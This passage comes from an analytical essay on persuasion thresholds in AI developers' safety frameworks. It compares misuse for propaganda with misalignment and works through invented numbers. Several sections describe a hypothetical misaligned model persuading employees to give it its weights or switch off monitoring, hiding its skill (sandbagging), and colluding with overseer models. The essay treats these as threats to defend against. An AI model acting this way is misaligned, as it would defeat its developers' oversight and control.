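- Nobody could have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
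- The harm would be immediate, or there would be no feasible way to repair it.

A propaganda campaign could fail several of these criteria. Few campaigns could be shown to have caused deaths on that scale, and opinions change slowly enough for others to respond. The fourth criterion, that the harm be new, is more debatable. Propaganda is old, but AI may make it much cheaper, and OpenAI counts a harm as new if it could not previously be caused at that cost.

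A misaligned model that persuades someone to give it its own weights meets the last two criteria better than misuse does. The harm could be immediate and irreversible, and no tool available in 2021 could have caused it. So even if OpenAI was right to stop tracking persuasion as misuse, the same criteria give it some reason to track persuasion under misalignment. OpenAI already covers part of this by studying, without formal thresholds, whether a model can undermine safeguards, for example by deceiving people or colluding with the models meant to oversee it. Winning over employees by argument would fit there too, but OpenAI does not list it.

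Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called the removal of persuasion the big change he was "definitely not okay with". He pointed out that persuasion wasn't among the abilities OpenAI would keep studying. He considered its inclusion a strength of the first version, and said similar frameworks at other companies lacked it. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules, and that the effect on politics was not yet clear.

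Usage rules restrict what customers may do, and the Model Spec describes how a model should behave, so it addresses propensity rather than capability. Misuse investigations can find a propaganda campaign only after it has started. Under these measures, a model could be twice as persuasive as its predecessor without triggering any commitment by OpenAI.

By late 2026, OpenAI had not publicly reversed the decision. In August it announced that it would rewrite the framework, but the changes it described concerned monitoring, hacking and keeping models within safe limits, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. That month, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still listed harmful persuasion among the framework's risk areas, which matches the 2023 version rather than the 2025 one.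 OpenAI has also reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and helping people to act for themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

OpenAI has done more about misalignment in general. In November, it said it was monitoring its leading models in most settings, including all internal work in which they use tools. This could catch a model pressing an employee for access, if the monitor recognised the attempt. But it does not establish how persuasive a model has to be before ordinary monitoring is no longer enough.

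Anthropic's policy has no persuasion threshold either. The European code requires every signatory to assess harmful manipulation but lets each set its own threshold. METR's template for signatories notes that the code doesn't prescribe the example risk tiers, and advises companies to define, for each risk, at least one tier beyond what their models can already do. Two companies could therefore follow the code with different thresholds, measured at different elicitation levels.

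### Separate thresholds for separate harms

Because the two threat models involve different harms, a developer that worries about both needs two thresholds, even if it tests the same refusal-free variant for each.

| | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Harm counted | Usually many people shifted slightly | A few key people shifted decisively |
| Statistic | Average effect on the intended audience | Success rate on hard targets |
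| Elicitation level | Whatever the relevant misusers can reach | Refusals removed, persuasion training added, with checks for sandbagging |
| Credit for safeguards | Yes, if they hold up under attack | None for refusals, some for monitoring and access controls |
| Similar ability in other public models | Lowers the added risk | Makes no difference |
| Internal use | Counts little | Counts as soon as employees rely on the model |

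The choice of statistic can change how two models compare. Suppose model A moves everyone by 8 points, and model B moves one person in ten by 80 points and the rest not at all. Their averages are the same, so a threshold based on the average would treat them as equally dangerous, and over a large public the marketing firm might be happy with either. Now suppose a misaligned model needs access that any one of twenty employees could give it, and each would have to move by at least 50 points to do so. Model A would never succeed, while model B would have about an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of convincing at least one employee.

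Misuse can target one person rather than a large public, as when a government's agents want to persuade a minister. The misuse threshold then also needs a success rate, measured on people who are used to being lobbied. This case still differs from misalignment because the agents have to get the model to help them, and could use another company's model instead.

Google's rules on internal use depend on whether it classifies a risk as misuse or misalignment. A model that reaches a misuse threshold needs approved safeguards against misuse before Google releases it to outsiders, but not before employees use it. Google considers ordinary controls, such as background checks and access limits, sufficient for employees who might misuse it. The misalignment rules also cover high-risk internal work, such as building security systems or automating AI research. A model above the manipulation threshold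 but below the stealth level could therefore advise Google's staff without the framework requiring any safeguards against its persuasiveness.

METR's template fits the misalignment case better. It calls for light tests during development, including before new teams get access to a model and before the company uses it to run significant internal operations. If one of these tests measured persuasion, the company would know how persuasive the model was before staff began taking its advice.

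### Half a point or eight

Suppose that the invented model moves people by 8 points without refusals, and that a persistent misuser can get 7.5 points out of the version on sale. Someone has already trained an open-weight model to reach 7. For a misuser who can use either, releasing the new model adds

7.5 − 7 = 0.5 points.

If the safeguards limited the misuser to 4.8 points, the release would add nothing.

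Google allows for this only when it decides whether to release a model that has reached a misuse threshold. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google considers the risk added by its own model likely to be low. The threshold compares the new model with a world without generative AI, so the open-weight model would not stop the new one from crossing it.

The discount makes no sense for misalignment. If the new model is working inside its developer and tries to get access to its own weights, the relevant figure is still 8 points, because an open-weight model on somebody else's computer doesn't make the developer's employees any harder to persuade. Google's framework mostly reflects this, since its example factors for judging safeguards against misalignment don't include other companies' models. But for both misuse and misalignment, it allows weaker security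 than it recommends if the company protects its weights at least as well as others protect similar models. Google notes that security also helps to stop a model from copying itself out, and weak security at another company doesn't reduce that danger.

Even for misuse, the half-point gain applies only to people with access to the 7-point model. Whoever paid to train that model may have kept it to themselves. A lone activist might have only an untrained open-weight model that reaches 5 points, so the new release would add 2.5. Someone who stole the new model would get its full 8 points at once, a gain of 1 over the 7-point model. They could then give it the same training as the open-weight model, and if that took it to 10 points, the gain would be 3.

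Small gains also add up. If ten companies in turn each release a model half a point better than the best one available, the ability available to propagandists rises by 5 points, yet each company can truthfully say that its own release made little difference. A developer can guard against this by keeping a second, fixed limit, such as one on total ability compared with a world without AI, and requiring strong safeguards above it whatever its competitors have done.

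Neither the 0.5 nor the 8 measures harm. Suppose the marketing firm completes 200,000 conversations in a country of 10 million people. If a one-point shift meant that one person in a hundred changed sides, which is a guess, the extra half-point would win over 1,000 more people. If 40 percent of the effect lasted a month, 400 of them would still hold the new view when parliament voted. The same half-point could therefore be harmless or decide a very close issue.

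The 8-point figure is an even weaker guide to misalignment risk, since it is compatible with either a 1 percent or a 20 percent chance that a given researcher would switch off the monitoring. If the researcher did, the harm would depend on what the model did next and whether another safeguard stopped it. The open-weight model does not reduce the figure here, but it is only a rough sign of the risk.

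### Room for later gains

A developer that acts only when a test shows a model at the threshold may act too late, since someone may soon find a better way to elicit the ability. Google therefore uses alert thresholds, which are meant to warn it that a model may cross the main threshold before the next full assessment. Google also allows for the limits of its tests and threat analysis, and if it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it adds safeguards as though the model had.

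If the threshold is *T* and better elicitation could raise the measured effect by a share *g* before the next assessment, the alert level should be no higher than

*T* / (1 + *g*).

The single instruction to use facts and evidence produced a gain of 27 percent. With that as the allowance and a threshold of 12 points, the alert level is about 9.4 points, and the invented model, at 8 points, is below it. But Hackenburg and colleagues' most promising combinations of model, instructions and training were 69 percent more persuasive than an average condition. With a 69 percent allowance, the alert level would be 7.1 points and the model would be above it. That allowance is too high for a single model, since part of the gain came from choosing better models, but 27 percent may be too low, because it comes from one prompt and leaves out training.

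Measurement error also reduces the margin. Suppose the 8-point estimate has a standard error of 1 point. Its one-sided 95 percent upper limit is then about 9.6 points, and a 27 percent gain would raise that to 12.2, just above the threshold. A developer could reduce the error by recruiting more participants but would still have to guess the gain.

When a model reaches an alert threshold but seems far from the main one, Google may raise the alert threshold. This can be the right response if a better test shows that the old level was too cautious and would only produce false alarms. But Google would be changing its own threshold just after a model had reached it. Publishing both levels and the reason for the change would let outsiders judge whether the evidence had improved or Google had loosened its standard. The independent analysis similarly criticizes the whole framework for relying on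 internal judgment and not specifying when outside experts would be involved or what they would see.

How long the margin has to last depends on how the company releases the model. For a closed model, it only has to last until the next test. METR's template provides for a full reassessment of a company's most capable model on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions, so *g* should cover six months of better prompts, tools and training. If the company publishes the weights, the margin has to cover every method anyone will find for as long as people use the model, and there is no defensible figure for that.

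A margin for misalignment should cover different errors. It should mainly allow for the model having hidden some of its skill, and for differences between the paid volunteers in the test and the colleagues a misaligned model would try to persuade. Outsiders finding better prompts matters less, because a misaligned model doesn't need them. If a model underperforms on purpose, OpenAI plans to use a method that overcomes this, or to take a cautious upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried. Suppose a model scores 5 points at first and 8 after a little training on persuasive conversations. The developer should use at least 8 and has reason to add more, since a model that hid 3 points may have hidden others.

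### Reach and skill

All these thresholds are meant to limit persuasive skill, but for propaganda, reach arguably matters more. An argument has no effect on someone who never reads it. The volunteers in the experiments were paid to keep talking, so the results don't show whether people would engage without payment.

The treaty campaign shows how large the difference could be. Suppose the firm contacts 4 million people and 5 percent of them finish a conversation, which gives the earlier figure of 200,000 conversations. Switching from the 7-point open-weight model to the new 7.5-point model would add half a point per conversation, or 100,000 points in total. If the firm instead kept the older model and used a better opening message to get 6 percent of people to finish, it would gain 40,000 conversations at 7 points each. That is 280,000 points, nearly three times the gain from switching models.

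On this view, the main danger of AI is that it lowers the cost of conversation. Kowal and colleagues give a related warning that low cost, together with skill, could let political actors try to manipulate hundreds of thousands of social media users with targeted messages. A developer who accepted this view would base its misuse threshold partly on cost, such as the price of changing one person's mind, and put more effort into finding networks of fake accounts. It would also worry more about open-weight models, even weaker ones, because nobody can ban their users.

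Google's framework takes some account of reach by treating a small private release as less risky than a large public one. But its manipulation threshold concerns changes that happen over the course of interactions with the model. Read narrowly, it leaves out a leaflet or video script that a model writes once and a campaign shows to millions of people who never talk to the model. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a short written message, but a message that reached twice as many people would have a larger total effect.

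Reach and skill are partly linked, though. A more skilful model may be better at getting strangers to reply and keeping them in the conversation, but the standard test doesn't measure this because its participants have already agreed to take part. Reach matters little to someone who wants to persuade a single minister and can already contact them.

A misaligned model already talks to the developer's employees every day as part of its job, so it doesn't have to buy advertisements or build a following. Its reach depends on how many people work with it and what each of them can approve. If it has an independent 1 percent chance of convincing each person, it will convince at least one of five people about 5 percent of the time, and at least one of two hundred about 87 percent of the time. Without making the model less persuasive, the developer can limit who is able to grant access to the weights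 or switch off the monitoring, which lowers the chance that the model convinces someone who can.
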